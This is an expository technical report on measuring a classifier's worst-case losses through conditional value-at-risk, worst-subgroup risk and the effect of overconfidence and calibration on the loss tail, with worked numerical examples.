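# Estimating a classifier's tail losses: why fitted conditional risk understates extreme errors

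## Losses, conditional risk and the average of the worst cases

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a patient record, to one of a fixed set of classes. People usually judge it by an average, either the share of test cases it gets right or its mean loss, where a loss is a numerical penalty for a wrong or unsure prediction. A classifier with a good average can still do very badly on a small part of the data, such as one region of a map or one kind of patient. Tail-loss estimation tries to measure how bad the worst part is, usually by the mean loss over the worst few per cent of cases. This measure comes from finance, where it is called conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR.

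The gap between the average and the worst part can be wide. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, compared four models that predict the right dose of the blood thinner warfarin, using records of 4,788 patients. The simplest of them, a linear model, did about as well as the more complex ones. But on the worst-off 5% of patients the estimated loss was as much as six times the average. (These models predict a quantity and not a class, but the measurement works the same way.)

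### From a prediction to a loss

Many classifiers output a probability for each class and not just a bare answer. Shown a satellite image, a two-class model might put probability 0.95 on "farmland" and 0.05 on "housing". Once the true label is known, a formula turns the prediction into a single number, the per-example loss, written ℓ. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, give two common choices. The 0-1 loss is 0 when the class with the highest probability is the true one and 1 when it is not, so its mean is simply the error rate. The cross-entropy loss, also known as log-loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true label:

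ℓ = −ln(p), where p is the probability of the true label.

Cross-entropy loss is about 0.05 when the classifier gives the true label probability 0.95. The loss rises to 0.69 at probability 0.5, 3 at 0.05, and 8 at one in 3,000. The 0-1 loss counts the last two cases as equal errors. Because cross-entropy has no upper limit, a handful of examples can strongly affect anything computed from it.

Training also uses losses. *Distributionally robust neural networks* formally states the goal as finding a model with the lowest expected loss over the distribution that the data come from. Nobody can compute that expectation directly, so the standard procedure, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss on the training data. Each training example counts equally in that average, so a group that makes up 4% of the data gets 4% of the weight, and a model can do poorly on it without raising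 the average much.

Losses on the training examples tend to underestimate future losses, because training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce those same losses. Evaluators therefore use held-out data, meaning labelled examples that were not used in training. Li and colleagues assume held-out data throughout. From here on, the classifier is fixed, and the losses under study are those it produces on held-out examples.

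### One thousand images

In an invented example, an evaluator tests a two-class classifier on 1,000 held-out images and records the cross-entropy loss on each one. The images fall into two groups, which might be two regions of the world.

| Group | Images | Images with a small loss | Images with a large loss | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 960 | 912 (95%) at 0.05 | 48 (5%) at 3 | 0.1975 |
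| B | 40 | 20 (50%) at 0.05 | 20 (50%) at 8 | 4.025 |

This classifier looks respectable by the usual measures. It gets 932 of the 1,000 images right, and its mean loss is (960 × 0.1975 + 40 × 4.025) / 1,000, or about 0.35. Neither figure shows how badly it does on group B, where it is right only about half the time and gives the true label a probability of about one in 3,000 whenever it is wrong. Group B makes up 4% of the images but accounts for 46% of the total loss.

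The group label plays the part of the attributes, written Z: the variables by which an evaluator defines subgroups. Z can be a single category, as here, or a list of several variables such as region, year and age. The conditional risk is the expected loss of the fixed classifier on examples with given attributes,

μ(Z) = E[ℓ | Z].

Taking the proportions in the table as the true ones for each group, the conditional risks are

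μ(A) = 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.1975

μ(B) = 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 8 = 4.025.

Every image in group B has a conditional risk of 4.025, including the 20 that the classifier got right with a loss of 0.05 each. This is because conditional risk is the expected loss for that kind of example rather than the loss on a single image.

Each held-out example yields one realised loss but does not reveal its conditional risk. Li and colleagues treat this as the main technical obstacle. In the example, no image has a loss close to either conditional risk, 0.1975 or 4.025. The evaluator can recover these two values only by averaging losses over the many images that share each value of Z.

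That approach fails once Z is detailed. In their work on satellite images, Li and colleagues let Z include longitude, latitude, cloud cover, region and year. Few images, if any, share exactly the same values for attributes like these. Using a few coarse groups instead can hide the worst errors. In the warfarin data, the prediction error varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either one alone, so an evaluator who checked age and race separately would have missed the patients for whom the model worked worst.

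### Quantiles and tail averages

Even if the conditional risks were known, the evaluator would need a rule for summarizing the worst of them in one number. The rule starts from a tail share α, the fraction of the data that counts as worst, such as 5%. The (1 − α) quantile is the smallest value with at least a 1 − α share of the conditional risks at or below it. When α = 5%, this is the 95% quantile, where the worst 5% begins.

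A quantile does not show how far the tail extends beyond it. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, describe a portfolio of Japanese shares and options that looked safe by its 95% quantile, with a 95% chance of gaining at least 205,927 in a day. In the remaining 5% of cases, it lost 1,183,040 on average. Larger losses in those cases would not have changed the quantile.

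The tail average fixes this by averaging all values in the worst α share. For a finite list, this means sorting the values and averaging the largest α share. If several examples share the cutoff value and only some of them fit into the tail, the calculation counts just enough of them to fill the share. Mansouri (2026) describes this in *Hidden Tails* as allowing fractional mass at a tied cutoff. Mansouri writes α = 0.95 for the average of the worst 5%, whereas this report writes α = 0.05.

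Individual losses and conditional risks have different tail averages, because the largest individual losses include unlucky draws from groups that are easy on average. The quantity defined next is the tail average of the conditional risks.

### The worst-subgroup loss

Li and colleagues start from a question about people or places: over all subgroups of at least a certain size, how high can the mean loss go? They fix a minimum share α and consider every subgroup, defined by Z, that holds at least that share of the data. The worst-subgroup loss is

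W_α = sup E_Q[μ(Z)], taken over all subgroups Q with a share of at least α.

The symbol "sup", for supremum, means the smallest number that no subgroup's mean loss exceeds, and in practice it can be read as "the highest". If W_α is below an acceptable limit, so is the mean loss of every subgroup of that size or larger, including those defined by combinations of attributes that nobody thought to check.

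A "subgroup" here is any mixture component with weight at least α, meaning that the full population can be split into the subgroup and a remainder. A subgroup can contain all the examples with one value of Z and a random half of those with another, but selection can depend only on Z. In the 1,000-image example, Z records only the group, so a subgroup can contain some or all of group B but cannot single out the 20 images with a loss of 8.

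This definition is hard to compute with because there are infinitely many possible subgroups. But choosing a subgroup amounts to reweighting the data, and the minimum share α means that no example's weight can rise to more than 1/α times its original weight. The mean is highest under that cap when the examples with the highest conditional risk get the maximum weight until the total weight is used up, which happens when they make up exactly an α share of the data. The worst subgroup of share at least α is therefore the α share with the highest conditional risk, and W_α is the tail average of μ(Z). *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations (2020)* uses the same equivalence in medicine and social science to find the subgroup for which a treatment works worst.

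In the 1,000-image example, the 40 images with the highest conditional risk are those in group B, so W at α = 4% is 4.025, more than eleven times the overall mean of 0.35. W stays at 4.025 for smaller α because all the images in group B have the same conditional risk. At α = 10% the tail must hold 100 images, 40 from group B and 60 from group A, so W is (40 × 4.025 + 60 × 0.1975) / 100, or about 1.73. At α = 100% the only possible subgroup is the whole data set, so W equals the overall mean.

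### A formula that finds the cutoff by itself

Most methods for estimating W_α use a different expression for the same number, which goes back to Rockafellar and Uryasev:

W_α = min over η of { η + E[(μ(Z) − η)₊] / α }.

Here η (eta) is a trial cutoff, and (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The expectation is therefore the average amount by which conditional risks exceed the cutoff, counting examples below the cutoff as zero.

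The minimum lies at the (1 − α) quantile, where exactly an α share of examples lies above the cutoff η. Raising η by a tiny step d increases the first term by d. It also shrinks the excess by d for every example above the cutoff, so the second term falls by d times the share of examples above the cutoff, divided by α. As η increases, the sum therefore falls while more than an α share lies above the cutoff, and rises once less than an α share does. At the quantile, the second term is the average excess within the worst α share, so adding the cutoff gives the mean loss of that share.

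In the 10% case, a cutoff of 0 gives 0.3506 / 0.10, or about 3.51. A cutoff of 1 leaves only group B above it and gives 1 + 0.04 × 3.025 / 0.10 = 2.21. The lowest value, about 1.73, matches the direct calculation. It occurs at η = 0.1975, which is both the conditional risk of group A and the 90% quantile.

At α = 4%, any cutoff from 0.1975 to 4.025 gives the same answer, 4.025, because exactly 4% of the images lie above the cutoff throughout that range and the two effects cancel. Rockafellar and Uryasev allow for this by showing that the best cutoffs can form an interval, with the quantile at its left end. Their proof assumes a loss distribution without jumps, which a list with only two distinct values violates. Their later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extends the theory to discrete distributions of this kind.

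The formula gives the tail average without first computing the quantile, and because the expression is convex in η (its graph has a single valley), a computer can easily find the minimum. A badly chosen cutoff can make the result too high but never too low, so if a tail average computed this way is too low, the error must come from the values that went into the formula.

The formula uses the true conditional risks μ(Z), which nobody observes. The common remedy is to fit a regression model that predicts an example's loss from its attributes, and to use its predictions in the formula instead. These predictions are called the fitted risk, written μ̂(Z).

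Fitted risks are sometimes much smaller than the largest losses, as in the satellite-image histograms of Li and colleagues. Anyone who relies on a tail average computed from fitted risks needs to know when this gap is an error and when it is only the ordinary difference between a single loss and an expected loss.

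## Choosing which tail to measure

A fitted risk estimates the average loss for one kind of example, so it usually lies below the largest single losses of that kind even when the fit is perfect. The size of the gap depends on which tail average the evaluator chooses. Losses vary because inputs differ and because inputs of the same kind can have different true labels. Löhr and colleagues point out that averaging over these two sources in different orders gives different results. Three versions are in use, all called CVaR.

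### Three tail averages

The tail average of raw losses is the mean of the largest α share of all per-example losses. It measures how bad the worst individual outcomes are, whoever they happen to. Löhr and colleagues choose it because, in safety-critical uses, they want large errors to be rare in the whole population, whatever their cause. Computing it requires only the recorded losses, without attributes or a regression.

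The tail average of conditional risk is the worst-subgroup loss W_α. It averages the loss within each kind of example before taking the tail, so it measures how badly the classifier does on the kinds of examples it handles worst. Researchers use it to study fairness and to train models that perform well for every group.

The mean of per-input tail averages is the average of the worst losses over the labels each input might have, averaged again across all inputs. It measures how bad an unlucky outcome is for a typical input. Econometricians estimate it in expected shortfall regression ("expected shortfall" is another name for CVaR). It is rarely available in machine learning because it requires the true distribution of labels for each input, and most data sets contain each input only once.

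The 1,000-image example gives a different figure for each, if the group is all that anyone knows about an image:

| Quantity | α = 4% | α = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Tail average of raw losses | 5.5 | 3.06 |
| Tail average of conditional risk, W_α | 4.025 | 1.73 |
| Mean of per-input tail averages | 3.2 | 1.78 |

At α = 4%, the tail holds 40 images. The 40 largest raw losses are the 20 losses of 8 in group B and 20 of the losses of 3 in group A, and the average of all 40 is 5.5. For the last row, the worst 4% of outcomes all have a loss of 3 within group A and 8 within group B, so the mean over images is 0.96 × 3 + 0.04 × 8 = 3.2.

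Löhr and colleagues object to the mean of per-input tail averages because small errors on many patients can offset large errors on a few. In the example, if a new version of the classifier cuts the large losses in group A from 3 to 2.9 but raises those in group B from 8 to 10, the mean of per-input tail averages falls from 3.2 to 3.18. However, the tail average of raw losses rises from 5.5 to 6.45, and W_α from 4.025 to 5.025.

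The literature uses "marginal" for two different tail averages. Löhr and colleagues call the tail average of raw losses the "marginal" CVaR. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) instead uses "marginal" for the tail average of conditional risk and "joint" for the tail average of raw losses.

### Why averaging lowers the tail

W_α can never exceed the tail average of raw losses at the same α. The reason lies in the function (x)₊ from the cutoff formula. It is convex, which means that its average over several values is at least as large as its value at their average. Applied to all examples with the same attributes, this gives

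(μ(Z) − η)₊ ≤ E[(ℓ − η)₊ | Z].

With a cutoff η of 1, for instance, the left side is zero for group A because its conditional risk of 0.1975 is below the cutoff. But 5% of its losses exceed the cutoff by 2, so the right side is 0.1. For group B, the left side is 3.025 and the right side is 3.5.

If we average both sides over Z, divide by α and add η, the left side becomes the cutoff formula for W_α and the right side becomes the same formula for raw losses. The left side is no larger than the right at any cutoff, so its minimum is no larger either. Duchi and colleagues reach the same ordering with Z as the whole input, and note that the two minimums are equal when the input fully determines the label.

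The mean of per-input tail averages cannot exceed the tail average of raw losses either, because it uses the best cutoff for each input instead of one cutoff for all inputs. This mean can be lower or higher than W_α. In the table, it is lower at α = 4% and higher at α = 10%.

By the same argument, making Z coarser can lower W_α but never raise it. If an evaluator replaces exact coordinates with regions, for example, each region's conditional risk is an average of the conditional risks inside it. Suppose that in group B all 20 large losses fall on cloudy images and all 20 small ones on clear images. For the same classifier and losses, W_α at α = 2% is 8 if Z includes both group and cloud cover, 4.025 if it includes only group, and 0.35 if it includes neither.

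At the fine end of this scale, Z contains the whole input and the true label. These determine a given classifier's loss, so the conditional risk equals the loss and W_α equals the tail average of raw losses.

Part of the gap between fitted risks and extreme losses would therefore remain even if the regression were perfect. A perfect regression on the group label would return 4.025 for every image in group B, although half of them have a loss of 8. At α = 4%, its tail average would be 1.475 below that of the raw losses, but it would be the correct tail average for risk conditional on the group label. The estimate is wrong only if it falls below 4.025, for instance because the regression pulls high values toward the overall mean (shrinkage). If Z is too coarse to distinguish the cloudy images, that is a separate problem, which a better regression on the same Z cannot fix.

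### High losses that come from noise

Raw losses give the higher number, but they aren't always the safer choice, because a large loss can be bad luck. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong show this with invented data in *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, an earlier version of their paper. They fit a straight line through the origin to data in which 85% of the points lie to the right of zero and have very noisy values, while the other 15% lie to the left and have no noise. No such line fits both sides. The line with the lowest average error follows the right-hand points. Its mean absolute error is 1 on the left and about 0.8 on the right, so it fits the left-hand group worse.

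The largest single errors, however, are mostly on the right, because of the noise there. A tail of raw losses consists mainly of right-hand points and overstates how badly any subgroup fares, while a tail of conditional risk identifies the left-hand group. The second is more useful to an evaluator who wants to know where the model needs work, since no model could have predicted the noise.

Repeated labels would separate noise from poor performance directly. If several annotators label each image, the mean loss on an image approximates its conditional risk. Duchi and colleagues prove that if losses have an upper limit, the error in W_α with n inputs and m labels per input shrinks in proportion to the larger of 1/√m and 1/√n. They regard repeated labels as a gold standard that few can reach, because many inputs describe a unique individual or event.

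The tail average of raw losses is still useful as an upper bound on the worst group's mean loss when nobody has recorded the groups. *Just Train Twice* (2021), a paper on training classifiers without group labels, notes that the bound holds if α is close to the size of the smallest group. In the image example, the raw figure of 5.5 at α = 4% is above group B's mean loss of 4.025. But an evaluator who did not know how small group B was and chose α = 10% would get 3.06, which is too low to be a bound.

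### Choosing the attributes

The choice of Z determines which subgroups the evaluator can find. Li and colleagues describe a range of choices, from a single variable, such as age, to the full input together with the true label, which is the most conservative. Combinations of variables, such as the age and race groups that mattered in the warfarin data, fall in between.

Including every variable in Z leaves few examples for each combination of attributes, and the worst subgroup may be one that nobody has reason to worry about. Duchi and colleagues suggest restricting Z to the variables whose mix might change, or across which people expect equal performance. Their example is image collections that come mostly from western Europe and the United States. Someone who wants a model to work equally well everywhere can let Z be location alone and treat all other variables as part of the randomness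 within a location.

Leaving variables out of Z can also hide poor performance, because W_α covers only subgroups that Z can define. Duchi and colleagues give the example of using the type of crime to predict whether someone will reoffend. People of different races who committed the same type of crime may reoffend at different rates, for reasons involving income or neighbourhood. If Z contains only the type of crime, the estimate averages over these differences, so a low W_α does not show that the model works well for each race.

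The true label is a special case because the classifier does not know it when it makes a prediction. Including it makes sense if the mix of classes may change after deployment, or if some classes are much harder than others. W_α then also covers a shift toward the hard classes. Without the label, the average for a region or year can hide a class on which the classifier nearly always fails. In Li and colleagues' satellite study, adding labels raised the estimates sharply.

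### Choosing the tail share

The tail share α sets the size of the smallest subgroup that W_α protects. Li and colleagues suggest basing it on a proxy group, a real group whose size stands in for the sizes of the groups that matter. For warfarin, they suppose the aim is good performance for patients of every race aged 50 or over. The smallest of these groups makes up 5% of the data, so they set α = 5%. The resulting figure also covers groups of that size that are not defined by age or race.

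The amount of data limits how small α can be. With 4,788 patients, a 5% tail contains about 239 people, and a 0.5% tail would contain only 24. Li and colleagues therefore advise weighing α against the size of the data set and the complexity of Z.

Sometimes it is easier to say what loss is acceptable than what size of group matters. In that case the evaluator can fix a maximum acceptable mean loss, ℓ̄, and look for the smallest tail share that meets it:

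α* = inf{α : W_α ≤ ℓ̄}.

("inf" can be read here as "the smallest".) Li and colleagues call α* a certificate of robustness. A small α* means that even small subgroups have an acceptable mean loss, while a large one means that the model can fail on a big part of the population. W_α never rises as α grows, so a computer can find the crossing point by repeatedly halving an interval.

In the image example, a limit of 1 gives an α* of about 19%, so no subgroup with at least that share of the images has a mean loss above 1. With a stricter limit of 0.5, α* is about 51%, so some subgroups containing half of the images have a mean loss above 0.5.

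Fitted risks that are too low make the certificate look better than it should. If a regression estimated the risk as 3 for group B and 0.24 for group A, the overall mean would still be 0.35, but the estimate of α* for a limit of 1 would drop from 19% to 14.5%. Li and colleagues prove a bound on the relative error of the estimated certificate, which holds with high probability unless the true α* is below a floor the evaluator sets. The bound becomes loose as the floor approaches zero. They suspect that no method can avoid this, because so little of the data then affects the estimate.

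### The warfarin study

Li and colleagues make these choices in a study of warfarin dosing, a regression task. The right dose can differ by a factor of ten between patients, and doctors often find it by trial and error. The data record the dose that worked for each patient, along with demographic details, genetic markers, other medication, existing conditions and the reason for treatment.

Earlier research had found that a plain linear model predicted the dose better on average than several more complex methods, including neural networks. Li and colleagues asked whether it also compared well on the patients whose doses it predicted worst. They compared linear regression, ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients) and two methods that combine many decision trees, XGBoost and random forests. The loss was the squared error in the square root of the dose.

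They let Z be the complete set of features because, they argue, a dosing model should be safe for all patients, whatever their genes or medical history. They call this choice extra conservative, but adding the correct dose to Z would be more conservative still. Two patients with identical records may need different doses, and the conditional risk given only the features averages over that difference.

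The linear model stayed close to the other three even at α = 5%, so on this evidence a hospital loses little by choosing the simplest and most interpretable model. The models share a loss of up to six times the average on the worst-off 5%, a weakness that comparing them with each other would not have revealed. Because the loss is a squared error, a sixfold loss corresponds to a typical error about 2.4 times as large. The sixfold figure depends heavily on the regression that estimates the conditional risk, since few patients have exactly the same record.

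### Named groups and unnamed ones

A simpler approach is to list the groups that matter and compute the mean loss of each. The main objection is that people often cannot list them, because the worst-off group is an unforeseen combination of traits or because the law or privacy concerns keep the relevant trait out of the data. Duchi and colleagues mention that lenders in the United States may not ask loan applicants about race, except to show that they comply with anti-discrimination rules. W_α does not need a list, but it still needs some attributes in Z related to the missing trait.

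Named groups have advantages too. A named group's mean loss is a plain average of observed losses, so regression cannot flatten it. In the image example, the 40 losses in group B average 4.025 with a standard error of about 0.63, which is imprecise but not biased downward. A named group can also be smaller than a fraction α of the data. At α = 10%, W_α is 1.73, and that figure alone would not show an evaluator that group B's mean loss is more than twice as high. The subgroup behind W_α may be a mix of unrelated cases, which is harder to explain or act on than a result for, say, patients over 70.

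Testing every named group becomes impractical when there are many attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups, and twenty define more than a million. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, study how much data such a test needs. The usual criterion is the largest gap between any group's rate (for example, its error rate) and the average rate. They prove that distinguishing a largest gap of zero from one of at least ε can require a sample size proportional to the number of groups. They propose using the mean gap over the worst share of groups instead, such as the worst 10% by weight. With ε and that share fixed, the number of samples needed grows only with the square root of the number of groups.

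The test needs fewer samples because it estimates how much error rates vary between groups, rather than the rate of each group. This variance must be large if the worst 10% of groups have a large mean gap. Calculating it requires the square of each group's error rate, which can be estimated from pairs of examples from the same group, because the chance that the classifier gets both wrong is the error rate squared. If all groups are equally common, such pairs start to appear once the number of samples reaches roughly the square root of the number of groups, just as two people in a fairly small crowd often share a birthday. An auditor who can choose whom to sample can use even fewer samples by picking groups at random and drawing two examples from each. The number of samples needed then no longer depends on the number of groups, as long as no single group dominates.

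For 50,000 samples and a gap of 0.1, Monteiro Paes and colleagues put the limit at about 200,000 groups for the largest gap and about 39 million for the mean gap over the worst 10% (α = 0.9 in their notation). Both figures come from bounds on what any test could achieve, and they allow a 45% chance of a wrong answer, close to the 50% from tossing a coin. In simulations with 1,024 groups, the CVaR test usually beat a test of the largest gap, but when all groups were equally common, it did so only if the auditor could choose which groups to sample.

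A CVaR test gives a weaker guarantee than a test of the largest gap. The mean gap over the worst groups cannot exceed the largest gap, so a CVaR test that finds a problem is evidence of a problem in at least one group. Finding nothing is less informative, because a large gap in one small group may barely change the average, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues warn that their method may overlook very rare groups. Their theory also covers only yes-or-no outcomes, so an auditor can apply it to error rates but not to cross-entropy losses. An auditor concerned about a particular small group should compute its mean loss directly, whatever the tail average shows.

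## Recording the losses: why confident mistakes make a long right tail

After choosing Z and α, the evaluator runs the classifier on held-out examples and records the loss on each one. With cross-entropy loss, most of the losses are usually close to zero, and a few are very large because the classifier was confident and wrong. Ordinary training can make these large losses larger even while it makes the classifier more accurate.

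### What a confident mistake costs

If a two-class classifier gives the wrong class a probability of 0.9, the true label gets 0.1 and the loss is −ln(0.1), or 2.3. At 0.99 the loss is 4.6, and at 0.999999 it is 13.8. Every tenfold cut in the true label's probability adds another 2.3 to the loss.

The same increase in confidence reduces the loss on a correct prediction very little. That loss is 0.105 at confidence 0.9, 0.01 at 0.99 and practically zero at 0.999999. Going from 0.99 to 0.999999 therefore reduces the loss by 0.01 when the classifier is right and raises it by 9.2 when it is wrong, so the average loss falls only if fewer than about one in 900 such predictions are wrong.

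A large network can meet that condition on its training data because it can learn to classify every training example correctly. To see what happens next, it helps to look at the raw scores (also called logits) that the network computes for each class before it converts them into probabilities. With two classes, only the gap d between the two scores matters:

loss if right = ln(1 + e^(−d))

loss if wrong = ln(1 + e^d), which is close to d when d is large.

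Suppose training doubles all the raw scores. The predicted classes stay the same, but a gap of 5 becomes a gap of 10. The loss on a correct prediction falls from 0.0067 to 0.00005, while the loss on a wrong one rises from 5 to 10. If every training example is classified correctly, scaling up the scores always lowers the training loss. It also raises the loss on held-out examples that the classifier gets wrong, roughly in proportion to the scores.

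### Why training keeps raising confidence

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out the theory for linear classifiers. They assume that the training data are separable, meaning that some linear boundary puts every training example on the correct side. Gradient descent then adjusts the classifier's weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. No finite weights reach the minimum, because larger weights always give a slightly lower loss. After t steps the weights are

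w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t),

where ŵ defines the boundary with the widest margin between the classes and ρ(t) is a remainder that grows much more slowly than ln t, if it grows at all. The direction of the weights settles down while their size keeps growing.

The training loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t. But if a held-out example lies on the wrong side of the widest-margin boundary, with a score of −m under ŵ, its loss grows roughly as m ln t, so training for ten times as many steps adds about 2.3m. One such example makes the total validation loss grow without limit.

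Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| | After 50 epochs | After 4,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the last layer's weights | 13.6 | 27.5 |
| Training error | 4% | 0% |
| Training loss | 0.1 | 0.00003 |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 8.9% |
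| Validation loss | 0.52 | 1.18 |

The network made fewer mistakes, but its mean loss more than doubled. If its mistakes accounted for all of the validation loss, the mean loss per mistake rose from about 4 to about 13. Soudry and colleagues conclude that developers should not use validation loss to decide when to stop training, because the classifier may still be improving. That is sound advice for anyone who needs only the predicted class, but the mistakes have become more harmful to anyone who uses the probabilities.

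For deep networks, the proof covers only special cases, such as training a single layer under restrictive conditions. It also assumes that nothing limits the growth of the weights. Many training procedures include weight decay, a penalty on large weights that stops them from growing forever.

### What early experiments found

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made the effect widely known. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence, the probability it gives to its predicted class, matches how often it is right, so 80% of predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. To compute it, an evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between each bin's mean confidence and its accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

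Guo and colleagues compared a small, older 5-layer network with a 110-layer ResNet on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100. The ResNet had a much lower error rate (28% against 45%) but a higher calibration error (16.5% against 4.9%), and its confidence was well above its accuracy. During part of the training of a ResNet variant, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test loss rose. Calibration error was also larger in deeper networks, wider networks and networks trained with less weight decay, though Guo and colleagues do not claim to have shown that these differences caused it.

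In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020), Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs and tracked the test loss separately for correctly and incorrectly classified images. The mean test loss rose markedly after epoch 150, when the training schedule cut the step size by a factor of ten. The whole increase came from the misclassified images, while the loss on the correctly classified ones kept falling. The network's predicted probabilities became more concentrated on a single class in both groups, so its confidence in its wrong answers grew too.

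Stopping training earlier was not a full solution. When Mukhoti and colleagues picked the version of the network with the best calibration on validation data, its test error was significantly higher.

The standard explanation is overfitting, in which a model fits its training data too closely, but this may be incomplete. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) cites theoretical work on logistic regression in which calibration does not simply get worse as the number of parameters grows.

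### Are current classifiers still overconfident?

Whether an image classifier is overconfident now depends on how it was trained. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared older designs with three newer ones, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. The newer models were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their confidence implied. ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate and had a calibration error of 9.4% from underconfidence, whereas the ResNets of 2017 were overconfident. The likely reasons include training on very large image collections and stronger measures against overfitting, but the study did not test these separately.

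The finding did not carry over to medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned two of the newer designs and two older ones on four medical data sets, and found that convolutional networks, old or new, were better calibrated than transformers. On skin images with added distortions, calibration error again rose along with classification error.

Training from scratch with cross-entropy still tends to produce overconfident classifiers. *Uncertainty Weighted Gradients for Model Calibration* (2025) reports experiments in which such networks often ended training nearly 100% confident even in their wrong predictions. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports that when training data are scarce, networks trained with cross-entropy, and with several alternatives to it, are overconfident in their most confident predictions.

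Language models can also act as classifiers. An evaluator puts the question in a prompt and reads off the probability the model gives each possible label. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) tested four models this way in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, with labelled examples in the prompt. Average calibration errors ranged from about 8% for Qwen3.5-9B to 26% for Phi-4-mini, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 10–12% on a smaller set of tasks. Adding examples usually raised accuracy but improved calibration only slightly.

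Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) found in *Know When You're Wrong* that the confidence of several open models jumps to nearly 1 once accuracy passes some threshold. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, Gemma 3 4B was right 63.1% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.357, close to the 0.369 it would have had if it had given every answer full confidence. GLM-4 was an exception, with calibration errors between 0.016 and 0.086 on the four classification tasks.

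Xie and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to reinforcement learning, usually the last stage of training. It rewards preferred outputs and so concentrates probability on them. Cross-entropy training on representative examples instead pushes probabilities toward the frequencies in the data. After they trained Qwen3-4B further on labelled examples, its average calibration error fell from 0.163 to 0.034. This seems to conflict with the experiments on image networks, where cross-entropy training itself led to overconfidence. The difference may be how long training continues after the model has fitted its examples.

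Overconfidence can also depend on task difficulty. In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to state how likely their answers were to be right. Average stated confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on hard tasks, such as logic questions from a law school admission test, and mostly underconfident on easy ones. If this holds for label probabilities too, the hardest subgroups would combine many mistakes with too much confidence, lengthening the right tail of the losses.

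In *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026), however, wrong answers mostly had lower confidence than right ones, and two 70-billion-parameter models made few confident mistakes. The exceptions were certain especially difficult sentence types. None of these language-model studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, so an evaluator should measure the model at hand instead of assuming either pattern.

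A classifier can have a small calibration error and still have a long tail of losses. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 predictions are wrong with confidence 0.999999. They can add at most about 0.1 percentage points to the calibration error. But at α = 1%, the tail of raw losses contains 100 examples, and those 10 contribute 1.38 to its average. An underconfident model can also make such mistakes, because it is underconfident only on average.

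### How heavy the tail is

Since ℓ = −ln(p), a loss above t is the same event as a true-label probability below e^(−t):

P(ℓ > t) = P(p < e^(−t)).

The shape of the loss tail therefore depends on how often p comes close to zero. A simple assumption is that, near zero, p has a density proportional to p^(a−1) for some positive number a. Integrating from 0 to x gives a probability proportional to x^a, and putting x = e^(−t) gives

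P(ℓ > t) ∝ e^(−at).

This is an exponential tail with rate a. When a = 1, losses above t + 2.3 are a tenth as common as losses above t. When a = 0.5, the same tenfold drop requires an increase of 4.6. The average of raw losses above a high cutoff is the cutoff plus 1/a.

Under the assumption above, cross-entropy losses have a long tail but not a heavy one in the strict sense. Statisticians usually reserve "heavy" for tails that fall more slowly than any exponential, such as a power law, where P(ℓ > t) is proportional to t^(−k), though people often use the word for tails like this one too. The difference matters far out in the tail. Suppose that 1% of losses exceed 5. With an exponential tail of rate 0.5, about 0.0006% exceed 20. With a power law and k = 2, about 0.06% do, roughly a hundred times as many.

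That assumption can fail. If a classifier's raw scores have an upper limit, its losses do too. For the losses to follow a power law, the gaps between raw scores would have to follow one too, and the classifier would sometimes have to give the true label a probability as small as 10^(−100). Checking the tail's shape and fitting a distribution to it is a separate step, which matters when the evaluator needs to estimate losses rarer than any in the data.

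Calibration limits how often large losses should occur. In a two-class problem, a loss above t (for t of at least 0.69) means that the classifier was wrong with confidence above 1 − e^(−t). If it is calibrated, less than a fraction e^(−t) of such confident predictions are wrong, so less than that fraction of all examples have a loss above t. Fewer than 1% of examples should have a loss above 4.6, and fewer than one in a million should have a loss above 13.8. With K classes, the limit is K − 1 times as high, provided that the probabilities of all classes are calibrated.

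A calibrated classifier therefore has a rate a of at least 1, and a lower rate points to overconfidence or wrong labels. The classifier in the 1,000-image example fails this check. It has a loss of 8 on 2% of its images, while a calibrated classifier would have a loss that high on at most about one image in 3,000.

### Cross-entropy, Brier or 0-1 loss

The evaluator can limit the tail by choosing a different loss. The Brier loss is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, written as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, summed over the classes. It cannot exceed 2. For a wrong two-class prediction, the three losses are:

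| Confidence in the wrong class | Cross-entropy | Brier | 0-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 1.62 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 1.96 | 1 |
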